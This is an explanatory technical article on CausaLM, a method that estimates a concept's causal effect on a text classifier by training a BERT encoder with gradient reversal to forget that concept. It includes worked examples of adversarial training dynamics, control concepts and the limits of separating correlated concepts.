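# Training text encoders to forget a concept in order to estimate its causal effect

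## The question the method answers and the ideas it needs

CausaLM is a method for estimating how much a concept in a text, such as the gender of the person described or the use of adjectives, changes a text classifier's predictions. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) start with a neural network that turns texts into vectors. They train a copy of it until a classifier can no longer identify the concept from the copy's vectors, then compare the predictions based on each network's vectors. The method belongs to research on explainability, the study of why trained models give the outputs they do.

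The running example is a CNN commentary on a State of the Union address by Donald Trump. The writer calls the performance masterful and the president petty, angry, vindictive and deceptive. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the piece negative. The cause may be the adjectives or Trump's name. The two often appear together in a large collection of political commentary, because a liberal columnist writing about a conservative politician tends to use harsh adjectives. If the name causes the label, the classifier has a political bias and will probably mislabel a friendly article about Trump. If the adjectives cause it, the classifier is working roughly as intended. A tool that only measures correlations would flag the name in both cases.

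### From a text to a prediction

A text encoder is a neural network that turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers). These vectors are the text's representation, and a classifier takes them as input instead of the words. CausaLM uses BERT, an encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google (*BERT*, 2018). BERT cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller of its two versions. It produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token, which depends on the words to the token's left and right. BERT also adds an extra token at the start of every text, and that token's vector serves as a summary of the whole text.

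BERT gets its abilities from pre-training, a long first round of training on text without human labels. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random as targets. They replaced most of the targets with a blank marker, swapped some for random tokens and left the rest unchanged, then trained the network to give the original tokens a higher probability. In a second task, the network predicted whether one sentence followed another in the source text, which was true half the time. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Information about a person's gender helps the network fill a gap such as "she forgot ___ coat", so that information ends up in the vectors even though neither task targets it directly. The same holds for topic, tone and grammar.

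To make a sentiment classifier out of BERT, one adds a classifier head, a small layer that turns the summary vector into one probability per class. For two classes, this layer adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights to BERT's 110 million. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the weights on texts with sentiment labels. Feder and colleagues instead use "fine-tuning" for an optional stage between pre-training and training on the labelled task, in which the encoder is trained further on other data or objectives. Their intervention takes place in that stage.

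A probe can show that a sentiment classifier's representation contains information about gender, but not whether the classifier relies on it. A probe is a separate classifier that takes the finished vectors as input and tries to predict a property of the text. Belinkov (2021) argues in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, that a probe's success doesn't establish that the original model uses the property. The probe is trained separately from the model, and the model's own task plays no part in the probe's training. Belinkov reports an experiment in which he and two co-workers built training sets where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the resulting representations.

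### Observing a concept and intervening on it

The causal effect here is how the prediction would change if the adjectives were different and everything else stayed the same. Correlated concepts make this effect hard to estimate from ordinary data. A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, producing a correlation between them that the cause itself does not explain. In the commentary example, the politician is a confounder because who the article is about affects both the writer's choice of adjectives and the rest of the text, which in turn affects the prediction.

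Researchers draw such assumptions as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the graph for the commentary, arrows run from the concepts (adjectives, politician) to the text, from the text to its representation, and from the representation to the classifier's output. A dashed line between the two concepts means that one may influence the other or that both may have a common cause, such as the columnist's politics. The steps from the text to the output are known exactly, because one can run the encoder and the classifier on any text, but the arrows from the concepts to the text are a hypothesis about how people write.

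The graph lets us separate observing a concept from intervening on it, a distinction we blur in ordinary language. We observe a concept when we select the articles that happen to contain harsh adjectives and look at the predictions for them. One politician will be overrepresented in these articles. We intervene when we set the concept ourselves, as if an editor added harsh adjectives to every article or removed them, whoever the article was about. The do-operator, from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, denotes an intervention. The expression $do(C=1)$ means that someone makes the concept present, while $C=1$ means that it was found to be present.

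Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, used the do-operator to define the quantity that CausaLM is after. They worked with images. Imagine a classifier that recognises bicycles, and a training set in which bicycles and cars often appear together. If someone edits the cars out of the pictures and the bicycle score hardly moves, cars have no effect on the classifier, however strong the correlation. For a concept $C$ that is either present or absent and a classifier $f$, the causal concept effect is

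$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = E[f(X) \mid do(C=1)] - E[f(X) \mid do(C=0)]$$

where $X$ is the input and $E$ stands for the average over inputs. In words: the average output when the concept is present in every input, minus the average output when it is absent from every input, with the other concepts left as they were.

An invented example shows how far the observed difference can be from the causal effect. A classifier gives each of 200 articles, half about politician A and half about politician B, a probability of being negative. Being about A adds 0.40 to that probability, and harsh adjectives add 0.10.

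| Articles | Number | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A, harsh adjectives | 80 | 0.80 |
| Politician A, no harsh adjectives | 20 | 0.70 |
| Politician B, harsh adjectives | 20 | 0.40 |
| Politician B, no harsh adjectives | 80 | 0.30 |

The 100 articles with harsh adjectives have an average of (80 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.40) / 100 = 0.72, and the 100 without them have an average of (20 × 0.70 + 80 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.38. The observed difference is 0.34, more than three times the real effect. If we intervene so that all 200 articles have harsh adjectives, the average is (0.80 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.60. If none have them, it is (0.70 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.50. The causal concept effect is therefore 0.10, which matches the real effect. The other 0.24 of the observed difference comes from the politician. Politician A is the subject of 80% of the articles with harsh adjectives but only 20% of the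 others, a gap of 0.6, and articles about A average 0.40 higher whether or not they have harsh adjectives, so the politician contributes 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24.

The error can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect. If the columnists were harsh about B and mild about A, so that the 80s and 20s in the table swapped places, the observed difference would be 0.48 − 0.62 = −0.14. Harsh adjectives would then appear to make the classifier rate articles as less negative, when they actually make it rate them as more negative.

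Goyal and colleagues saw this in a toy experiment. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Its prediction stayed the same when only the colour of a bar changed, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an explanation method that relies on correlation, still gave colour an importance score of 1.0.

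Feder and colleagues modified the definition by adding up the absolute values of the differences for all classes. In the invented example, the probability of "negative" rises by 0.10 and that of "positive" falls by 0.10, so the effect becomes 0.20. The sum measures the size of the concept's effect but no longer its direction.

### Why the authors changed the representation

In the table, we can remove the confounding by comparing articles about A only with other articles about A, and likewise for B. Both comparisons give 0.10. This works because the politician is the only confounder and every article has a label for it. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the confounders for natural images, so they try to carry out the intervention itself, or approximate it. They used a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. The equivalent for an article would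 be a counterfactual text, which is the article as it would have been written with a different value of the concept and all else equal.

For some concepts, a program can write such texts. Feder and colleagues delete the adjectives from product reviews, so that "It's a lovely table" becomes "It's a table". This method is rough, because adjectives carry only part of the abstract concept they want to study. Changing which politician an article is about is much harder. Someone who replaces the name must also deal with the topics, allies and events associated with that politician, and Feder and colleagues expect that a classifier could still tell whom the article is about after the name is gone. People can also do the rewriting. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit restaurant reviews, for instance by changing the lobster from excellent to terrible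 while keeping the rude waiter. They began with 2,299 reviews, ended with 15,089 texts, and had five workers check each edit.

When Feder and colleagues submitted their article in June 2020, they judged that automatically producing texts that differ in only one concept was "still intractable in most cases involving natural language". They therefore changed the encoder instead of the text. In the causal graph, this intervenes on the step from text to representation and leaves the concepts and the text as they are. The new encoder should lead to the same prediction for any two texts that differ only in the concept. An encoder that gave every text the same vector would meet this condition perfectly, so the new encoder must also represent all the other concepts much as the original one does.

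Large language models have since made the judgement of 2020 obsolete by writing counterfactual texts on request, but these texts are not always a good substitute for an intervention. *RATE* (2024) describes a simple check in which a model changes one attribute of a text and then changes it back. The scores of the twice-rewritten texts differed from those of the originals, so the rewriting had altered other things too. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) compared effect estimates with reference effects on synthetic texts whose generating process they had specified. Estimates from edits by language models had an average error of 0.55, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The error was 0.34 for a method that instead finds an existing text with the other value of the concept and a similar representation in a fine-tuned encoder. This is a good reason to keep working with representations,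 but a much weaker reason to erase concepts from them, because the only erasure method in the comparison, tested on a single dataset, had an error of 0.65.

### The procedure in four steps

1. **Choose the concepts from a causal graph.** The analyst draws a graph of what shapes the texts and picks the treated concept, whose effect is in question, and one or more control concepts that might confound it. In the commentary example adjectives are the treated concept and the politician is the control concept. The graph is an assumption and the data cannot supply it. Feder and colleagues reply that any explanation of a model rests on such assumptions and that it is better to state them. A confounder missing from the graph gets no protection in the next step.

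2. **Train the counterfactual encoder.** The analyst takes a copy of the pre-trained BERT and continues its training on the classifier's own texts, with the masked words and the sentence pairs as before. Two kinds of head join in. One tries to predict the treated concept, and a device called gradient reversal changes the encoder so that this head fails. The others predict the control concepts, and here the encoder changes so that they succeed. No text needs rewriting, but the training texts do need labels for the concepts.

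3. **Train a classifier on each encoder.** The original encoder and the counterfactual encoder each get a head for the task of interest, here sentiment, and both train on the same labelled examples. This happens after the forgetting is finished, so the sentiment task and the forgetting do not pull on the encoder at the same moment.

4. **Compare the predictions.** Each test text goes through both classifiers. The average size of the difference between their output probabilities is the effect estimate, which the authors call TReATE. It equals the effect of the adjectives only if the two encoders differ in their treatment of adjectives and in nothing else. Information about adjectives that survives in the counterfactual encoder (leakage) breaks this condition, and so does damage to what it records about the politician.

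## How the encoder is trained to forget a concept

CausaLM cannot estimate an effect well without a good counterfactual encoder. Each head used to train this encoder has a loss, which measures how bad the head's predictions are. Feder and colleagues use cross-entropy as the loss for every head. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.1 gives 2.303.

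### The training loss

For $n$ training examples, the full loss (Equation 9 in the CausaLM paper) is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathcal{L}^i_{mlm}(\theta_{bert},\theta_{mlm}) + \mathcal{L}^i_{nsp}(\theta_{bert},\theta_{nsp}) + \mathcal{L}^i_{cc}(\theta_{bert},\theta_{cc}) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}^i_{tc}(\theta_{bert},\theta_{tc})\Big)$$

Each $\theta$ is a set of weights: $\theta_{bert}$ belongs to the encoder and the other four belong to the heads.

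The first two terms, $\mathcal{L}_{mlm}$ for the masked words and $\mathcal{L}_{nsp}$ for the sentence pairs, continue BERT's pre-training and keep the encoder useful as a language model. The third term, $\mathcal{L}_{cc}$, is the loss of the head that predicts the control concept. Without these three terms, the encoder could give every text the same vector.

The last term is the loss of the adversary, the head that predicts the treated concept. It is subtracted, so the total falls as the adversary's loss rises. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting counts relative to the other three tasks.

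Minimising this total over all the weights at once would fail. The adversary's own weights could push the total down by giving the right answer a probability close to zero on every text. The adversary's loss would be enormous, the total would be far below zero, and the encoder would have forgotten nothing. The two sides therefore need different goals. The encoder and the other heads minimise the total, while the adversary minimises its own loss, which is the same as maximising the total:

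$$\hat\theta_{bert},\hat\theta_{mlm},\hat\theta_{nsp},\hat\theta_{cc} = \arg\min \mathcal{L}, \qquad \hat\theta_{tc} = \arg\max \mathcal{L}$$

A solution is a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing only its own weights.

### One training step

Training a neural network moves each weight a small distance against the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The gradient is computed backwards, from the loss through the head and then through the encoder. Gradient reversal adds a layer between the encoder and the adversary that leaves the vectors unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass. This layer supplies the minus sign in Equation 9, so a program can add up the four losses and run ordinary training.

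An invented example with a one-dimensional representation shows the arithmetic. Let $x$ be 1 if a sentence is about a woman and −1 if it is about a man. The encoder has one weight $w$ and produces the representation $z = wx$. The adversary has one weight $a$ and gives "woman" the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-az}}$$

Both weights start at 1, $\lambda$ is 1, and each update is 0.5 times the gradient. We leave out the other three losses.

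On the forward pass, the encoder receives the sentence "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", for which $x = 1$ and so $z = 1$. The adversary gives "woman" a probability of 0.731, so its loss is 0.313.

The backward pass starts at the adversary. The gradient of the loss with respect to $a$ is $(p-1)z = -0.269$, so raising $a$ reduces the loss. The update raises $a$ from 1 to 1.134, and the adversary then predicts gender from $z$ better.

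The gradient that then flows back towards the encoder, taken with respect to $z$, is $(p-1)a = -0.269$. Ordinary training would use this gradient unchanged and raise $w$ to 1.134 as well, making the two genders easier to tell apart. The reversal layer changes its sign to give +0.269, so $w$ falls to 0.866 and the representations of women and men move closer together.

With both new weights, the adversary's probability is 0.727 and its loss is 0.318. The encoder's update raised the loss slightly more than the adversary's update lowered it. A sentence about a man gives the same updates, because the signs cancel.

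### From domain adaptation to concept removal

Gradient reversal comes from research on domain adaptation, in which a classifier trained on one kind of data has to work on another kind that has no labels. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on book reviews might have to handle reviews of kitchen appliances. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the reversal layer in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) added a theoretical justification and more experiments.

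Ganin and colleagues justify their method with an earlier theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Under the theorem, a classifier's error on the new data is at most the sum of its error on the old data, a measure of how easily the old and new data can be told apart, and some further terms. A practical version of that measure is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier that guesses an example's domain, meaning which of the two kinds of data it belongs to. The measure is 2 when the guesses are always right and 0 when they are no better than a coin flip. Ganin and colleagues therefore train an adversary to guess the domain and use reversed gradients to make the network's representation useless for that guess.

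Feder and colleagues made the adversary predict a concept instead of a domain, and they changed when the forgetting happens. In the earlier method, the network learns its main task and forgets the domain at the same time, through the loss $\mathcal{L}_y - \lambda\mathcal{L}_d$, where $y$ is the task label and $d$ the domain. These two goals conflict if the information to be forgotten helps with the task. In one of the CausaLM datasets, for example, the share of adjectives in a review has a correlation of 0.76 with its sentiment label. Because information about adjectives helps predict sentiment, joint training would reward the encoder for keeping it and also penalise the encoder, through the adversary, for doing so. Feder and colleagues cite Elazar and Goldberg (2018) on this kind of conflict.

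CausaLM avoids this conflict by training the encoder to forget the concept in a separate stage, which makes no direct use of sentiment labels. However, the adversary is removed before sentiment training begins. If that training changes the encoder's weights, the loss does not penalize the encoder for relearning the concept.

Domain adaptation uses forgetting to improve accuracy on new data, so removing most of the information about the domain may be enough. CausaLM uses it to estimate a concept's causal effect, and any information about the concept that remains in the encoder can bias the estimate.

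### Three designs for the adversary

The adversary needs a label for the treated concept, and the possible sources of that label differ across the concepts in the CausaLM experiments.

| Treated concept | What the adversary predicts | Level | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Whether a masked word is an adjective | Single word | Automatic part-of-speech tagger |
| Topic | Whether the topic's probability is above the median | Whole review | Topic model |
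| Gender or race | Which of two groups the person belongs to | Whole text | Templates that generated the text |

To make the encoder forget adjectives, Feder and colleagues select every adjective in a text and an equal number of other words for masking, so that a random guess about which kind a word is would be right half the time. They follow BERT's masking rules, which replace 80% of the selected words with a blank marker. The adversary then predicts whether each selected word was originally an adjective.

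This task is narrower than forgetting adjectives altogether. Most of the selected words are hidden, so the adversary must rely on the context. In "It's a ___ table", the gap very probably holds an adjective, and the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to stop representing that fact. It puts much less direct pressure on what the encoder represents about a visible adjective, such as "lovely" in an unmasked sentence, though this is the information a sentiment classifier would use.

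The adjective adversary also conflicts with the masked-word task. To restore a masked "lovely", the encoder must produce a vector that makes "lovely" likely, and such a vector indicates that the word is probably an adjective. The encoder cannot fully satisfy both objectives, but it could store the information in a form that the masked-word head can use and the adversary cannot.

For topics, the labels come from a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The model gives each review a probability for each of 50 topics. Feder and colleagues pick the topic whose average probability is highest in one category of reviews, such as films, compared with its average in all the others. The adversary then predicts whether a review is above or below the median for that topic. (A summary table in the paper has "above average" instead, which would not guarantee equal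 halves.)

Splitting reviews into two halves by topic probability loses detail. Even if the adversary could do no better than chance at predicting which half a review came from, the representation could still contain information about the topic, such as whether the review is near the top or bottom of its half. The topics also overlap with sentiment. "Bad" is among the most important words of the film topic, along with "movie", "acting" and "plot", so an encoder that forgets this topic may also lose some information about opinions.

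The design is simplest for gender and race. The texts are short descriptions of a person's mood, generated from templates with slots for names and pronouns, so the labels are exact. The adversary takes the representation of the whole text as input and predicts either gender (male or female) or race (African-American or European). Feder and colleagues took these binary categories from the dataset they extended, and they note that gender and race are not binary in reality.

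The main training settings were the same for every concept. $\lambda$ was 1, and training ran for five epochs (passes through the data) and updated all 12 layers of the encoder. Each step used 6 examples for the reviews and 24 for the mood texts. These settings were not tuned because there were so many experiments, and only one random seed is listed. The results therefore don't show how much the forgetting depends on $\lambda$, or how much it would vary if the same training were repeated.

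### What the encoder would reach against a perfect adversary

Suppose the encoder stays fixed and the adversary has unlimited data, time and flexibility. Consider all the texts that share one representation $z$. Let $p(c\mid z)$ be the true share of these texts with concept value $c$, and let $q(c\mid z)$ be the probability that the adversary gives to that value. Its average loss on these texts is

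$$-\sum_c p(c\mid z)\ln q(c\mid z)$$

The adversary must choose the $q$ that minimizes this loss, with probabilities that add up to 1. Adding this condition with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $p(c\mid z)/q(c\mid z) = \mu$ for every $c$. Since both $p$ and $q$ add up to 1, $\mu$ must be 1, so $q = p$. The best adversary therefore outputs the true probability of the concept given the representation, as *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie et al., 2017) proved.

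The loss of this perfect adversary equals the conditional entropy $H(C\mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the concept that remains once we know the representation. Moyer and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, connect this to mutual information, which measures how much the representation tells us about the concept:

$$I(Z;C) = H(C) - H(C\mid Z)$$

$H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the concept before we see the representation. The encoder cannot change it because it depends only on the data, so maximising the adversary's loss minimises the mutual information. The mutual information reaches its minimum of zero when $p(c\mid z) = p(c)$ for every representation $z$. The adversary can then do no better than predict the concept's base rate in the data.

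An encoder might give half the sentences vector A and the other half vector B. If 80% of the A sentences and 20% of the B sentences are about women, and the rest are about men, the perfect adversary has a loss of 0.500. Its loss could be at most 0.693, because half of all the sentences are about women. The difference of 0.193 is the mutual information between the vector and gender. To remove it, the encoder must mix the sentences until half of those with each vector are about women. If 90% of all the sentences were about women, the target would be 90% for each vector, and the perfect adversary's loss could not exceed 0.325.

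Equation 9 contains three other losses, so even a perfect adversary does not guarantee complete forgetting. If we put the perfect adversary's loss into the equation and drop the constant, the encoder's goal becomes

$$\min\; \mathcal{L}_{mlm} + \mathcal{L}_{nsp} + \mathcal{L}_{cc} + \lambda I(Z;C)$$

Training penalizes the encoder for keeping information about the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The encoder keeps the information where it reduces the other losses by more than it adds to the penalty. For example, information about gender can reduce the masked-word loss because it helps to fill the gap in "she forgot ___ coat". It can also reduce the loss for predicting a control concept that correlates with gender.

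### Why training falls short of this

In practice, the adversary is a small network that trains only briefly against each version of the encoder. Moyer and colleagues point out that some of the error in adversarial methods may come from adversaries that have not reached their best possible loss. They suggest that training the adversary for longer could help, because its gradients would be closer to those of the best adversary. In CausaLM, the encoder and the adversary update at the same time, so each encoder update uses gradients from an adversary that was fitted to the encoder's earlier weights.

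The adversary's design also matters. Ganin and colleagues state that their theoretical guarantee needs a domain adversary at least as flexible as the classifier for the main task. The same reasoning applies to concepts, because training does not push the encoder to remove information that the later sentiment classifier can extract from the vectors but the adversary cannot. Feder and colleagues give their sentiment classifier the vectors of the individual tokens and the summary vector from the top layer, so an adversary that reads less than this may leave usable information behind.

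Simultaneous updates cause a different problem, as continuing the one-dimensional example shows. The table lists the two weights for seven steps. The last column shows the encoder's weight under an alternative objective, explained below.

| Step | Encoder weight $w$ | Adversary weight $a$ | Probability of the correct gender | $w$ with a 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
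| 1 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.36 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.50 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 6 | −0.34 | 1.51 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 7 | −0.82 | 1.40 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

After five steps, the encoder still represents gender, even though its weight is close to zero and the adversary gives the correct gender a probability of only 0.51. Sentences about women have a tiny positive representation and sentences about men a tiny negative one, so a new classifier with a weight of 200 would give the correct gender a probability of 0.99. The adversary's weight has not grown fast enough for it to detect such a small signal.

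In the sixth step, the encoder's weight becomes negative, so women now have negative representations and men have positive ones. The adversary still classifies positive numbers as women, so it is wrong about every sentence. Its loss rises to 0.99, and to 1.42 in the seventh step, which is an improvement under Equation 9. Yet the representations of the two genders are now almost as far apart as they were at the start. An attacker, meaning a new classifier trained on the finished encoder, would only have to swap the adversary's two answers to be right every time.

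On balanced data, a perfect adversary's average loss would never exceed 0.693, because it could always predict the base rate. A higher average loss is therefore a sign that the adversary has not adapted to the encoder's latest changes, and it is not evidence that the encoder has forgotten the concept.

The weights do not settle down later either. The only resting point in the example is where both weights are zero. With these simultaneous updates, each step multiplies $w^2 + a^2$ by a number greater than 1, so the weights circle that point and move further away from it. Smaller steps slow this drift but do not reverse it. A large network with three other losses may behave differently, since those losses also affect where the encoder ends up.

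The alternative is to train the encoder to make the adversary give each answer a probability of 50%, instead of making it fail. The adversary is still trained to predict the concept. If $p$ is the probability the adversary gives the correct answer, gradient reversal pushes its score for that answer down with a strength of $1-p$, while the 50% target pushes it down with a strength of $p-0.5$.

When the adversary is almost certain of the correct label, with $p = 0.99$, reversal gives a push of 0.01 and the 50% target gives 0.49. At $p = 0.5$, where the encoder should stop, reversal still gives a push of 0.5, while the 50% target gives none. At $p = 0.1$, reversal pushes even harder, with 0.9, in the wrong direction, while the 50% target pulls the score back. In the example, the encoder's weight shrinks towards zero under the 50% target and never changes sign.

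Training the encoder to bring the adversary's prediction to 50% removes the reward for predictable mistakes, but the encoder can still keep the concept in a form that a weak adversary fails to detect. The target must also match the base rate in the data. If 90% of the texts are about women, the target should be a predicted probability of 90% that a text is about a woman.

### Loss curves and reports of instability

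Feder and colleagues recorded the losses during the five epochs and compared them with those of an encoder trained on the same texts with the masked-word task alone. The adversary's loss typically settled after one or two epochs. Adding a control head made this loss rise during the first epoch, and it settled again soon afterward. In the adjective experiment, the loss rose earlier and higher with the control head and took longer to settle.

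The masked-word loss was slightly higher than in the comparison encoder when the concept to forget was gender, and lower when it was adjectives or topics. The paper concludes that the adversary does not drastically harm the stability of training or the encoder's representations.

The curves support a modest version of this conclusion, that training did not collapse and the encoder could still predict masked words, but they are weaker evidence of forgetting. A settled adversary loss can mean that the concept is gone or that this particular adversary can no longer detect it. The adjective result is especially hard to interpret because the masked-word task rewards the encoder for representing which gaps hold adjectives, while the adversarial training penalizes it for doing so. If the encoder had stopped representing this information, one would expect it to get worse at filling those gaps. The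 lower masked-word loss may mean that it kept the information in a form the adversary could not detect. These losses are also computed on the training data, so they do not measure how the encoder performs on new texts.

Each point on the curves is an average over 1,000 training steps, which hides faster swings. The gender dataset has 33,738 texts. At 24 texts per step, five passes take about 7,000 steps, which gives only seven points. For adjectives, the authors also plotted how much each loss varied within each block of 1,000 steps. By the end, the adversary's loss varied the least, which is evidence against large swings late in training, at least for that concept.

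Orgad and Belinkov (2022) had more trouble with adversarial training. In *BLIND*, they wanted to reduce gender and racial bias in text classifiers. They tried adversarial training early on, found it "highly unstable and impractical", and turned to a method that gives less weight to training examples on which an auxiliary classifier does well. They report no loss curves for the failed attempt, so it is unclear whether training cycled, collapsed or learned nothing. They were trying to remove bias while training for a task, whereas CausaLM removes the concept in a separate stage. That may be one reason Feder and colleagues had less trouble, though these experiments don't compare the two arrangements directly.

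Gradient reversal may have two further problems. The first is that the push on the encoder can be too weak. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey of methods for learning from few labels, notes that gradients can vanish under this objective. In the calculation above, an adversary that was 99% sure of the right answer gave the encoder a push of only 0.01. An adversary that learns much faster than the encoder could therefore nearly stop the forgetting.

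The second problem is that the gradient from the adversary can be too large. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, describes an earlier report that a single unusual example can produce a very large gradient and make training unstable. That report used gradient clipping to limit the size of the adversary's gradient. The published settings for CausaLM include no such limit, and their learning rate of 0.001 is 20 times the rate that Orgad and Belinkov used to train BERT itself.

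## How other concepts are kept, and when that conflicts with forgetting

An encoder trained only to forget gender may also lose information that tends to go with gender, a side effect called collateral loss. If the classifier relied on that information, its predictions will change, and the estimate of gender's effect will wrongly include that change.

The 200 invented articles about two politicians show how large the error can be. Most of the harsh articles are about A, and the politician affects the prediction more than the adjectives do. Suppose the classifier on the counterfactual encoder gives each article the average probability of the articles that share its representation.

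If this encoder forgets the adjectives and keeps the politician, every article about A gets 0.78 and every article about B gets 0.32. These values differ from the original ones by 0.03 on average. If the encoder also forgets the politician, every article gets 0.55, and the average difference rises to 0.23. Most of that difference comes from the politician, but the analyst would attribute all of it to the adjectives.

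### How a control head works

The adversary's gradient is reversed before it reaches the encoder, but the control head's gradient is not, so the encoder learns to make the control concept easier to predict. Feder and colleagues describe the control head as "opposing" the adversary.

The gradients for forgetting one concept and keeping another can cancel out. In the earlier example with the sentence about Sara, the encoder produced a single number, and the reversed gradient of +0.269 reduced the encoder's weight. Suppose we add a control head with a weight of 1, and the control label for this sentence matches the gender label. The control head's gradient is then −0.269, so the two gradients sum to zero and the encoder does not change. With one number, the encoder cannot keep one concept and drop the other. BERT's much longer vectors can store two unrelated concepts separately, but the extra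 numbers do not help if the concepts are correlated.

### Reading the controls off the graph

Feder and colleagues used causal graphs to choose the controls for four treated concepts.

In the adjective experiments, which use product and film reviews, the causal graph includes the other parts of speech as the concept to control for. The control head labels each word that is not an adjective as a noun, verb and so on. Adjectives are excluded from its loss because the head could otherwise learn to give them a label of their own. This control helps to preserve grammatical information, but it doesn't directly train the encoder to retain which product a review is about, which may also influence the reviewer's choice of adjectives.

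**Topics.** The topic model's probabilities add up to 1 for each review, so a review that is less about one topic must be more about others, and topics confound each other by design. The control is the topic second most associated with the same category of reviews. Its head uses above-or-below-median labels, as the adversary does.

**Gender and race.** Gender and race serve as controls for each other. The graph for the mood texts also contains place and emotion, but neither has a control head. A head for emotion would come close to training the encoder on the classifier's task, because the emotion word determines the mood label in these texts. The reason place has no head is less clear.

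The paper labels the control tasks "optional" in its summary table, but its conclusion describes the choice of controls as crucial and says to expect different estimates from different controls. The second description is more accurate, given how much the estimate changed in the invented example.

### Measured damage to the control concepts

To check whether forgetting one concept also removed others, Feder and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each control concept from the original encoder and from the counterfactual encoder. Accuracy was 2 to 10 percentage points lower with the counterfactual encoder. They call this difference very small and conclude that the counterfactual encoder kept the control concepts.

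However, ten points can matter a lot. Suppose the encoder in the invented example forgets the adjectives but also represents the wrong politician for a random 10% of the articles. The average change in the probability of "negative" then rises from 0.03 to 0.10. With errors in 2% of the articles, it rises to 0.05. The politician has four times the effect of the adjectives in this example, so a weaker confounder would distort the estimate less.

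The comparison also doesn't show how much the control heads helped, because it includes no counterfactual encoder trained without them. The paper also tests INLP, a different removal method that has no controls, and it overestimated the effects. Feder and colleagues suggest that the missing controls may be why.

They also tested using two controls for a topic instead of one. The treated concept was the topic most associated with films, the second control was the topic ranked third for films, and the test texts were film reviews. The three versions of the data differ in how strongly the film topic correlates with the sentiment label.

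| Version of the data | Correlation of topic and label | Estimate with one control | Estimate with two controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.002 | 0.207 | 0.190 |
| Gentle | 0.046 | 0.260 | 0.247 |
| Aggressive | 0.127 | 0.605 | 0.607 |

Adding a second control lowered the estimate by 8% and 5% in the first two versions and raised it slightly in the third. Feder and colleagues expected the estimate to fall as they added controls, and they take the decrease as a sign that the single-control estimates included some confounding. The changes could also be differences between training runs, since only one random seed is listed and these figures have no confidence intervals. An estimate that changes little under a second control could still be wrong, because 47 of the model's 50 topics still had no control head, and the true effect isn't available for comparison.

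Both tests cover only concepts that someone thought to name, and the authors acknowledge that the forgetting may have damaged other concepts. They say that they built the gender and topic datasets without further confounders, but then list topics among the cases where more confounders are likely. The first "topics" is probably a slip for race, because the race texts come from the same templates as the gender texts.

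Unnamed concepts are a larger problem outside such templates. In an appendix, Feder and colleagues discuss a fictional nursing note about a depressed patient, written in a verbose style. If one doctor writes verbose notes and also sees more patients with severe depression, a classifier may learn to treat verbosity as a sign of depression. Measuring the effect of style would require changing it while keeping the medical content. Word length is a common stand-in for style, but it also varies between sections of a note. For example, the section on vital signs has very short words. Replacing the long words could change more than style, and there would be no way to test for this in advance.

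### Why correlated concepts cannot be fully separated

Even with the right controls, the training loss can ask for two things that no encoder can deliver together. The CausaLM paper does not derive this limit, but it follows from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Processing a piece of data can destroy information about something else but cannot create any. Let $Z$ be the representation, $C$ the treated concept and $K$ the control concept. If we can compute $K$ exactly from $Z$, then

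$$I(Z;C) \ge I(K;C)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. A representation that fully determines the control thus carries at least as much information about the treated concept as the control does.

In the invented articles, someone who knows only the politician can guess "harsh" for A and "not harsh" for B and be right 80% of the time. An attacker can make the same guess from any encoder that preserves the politician perfectly, and so can always reach 80% accuracy. The mutual information therefore cannot fall below 0.193, the value in the earlier example with two vectors.

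*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that the limit also works in the other direction. The paper is about fairness, where the attribute to remove is something like gender and the information to keep is what a decision requires, but its theorem applies equally to a treated concept and a control.

If the encoder has forgotten the adjectives completely, any classifier on top of it must label the same share $s$ of articles as "about A", whether or not the adjectives are harsh. Of the articles with harsh adjectives, 80% are about A, so the error rate among them is at least $|0.8-s|$. Of the others, 20% are about A, so their error rate is at least $|s-0.2|$. The two error rates add up to at least 0.6 for any value of $s$. Since the two groups are equally large, the average error rate is at least 0.3, so no classifier can identify the politician with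 more than 70% accuracy.

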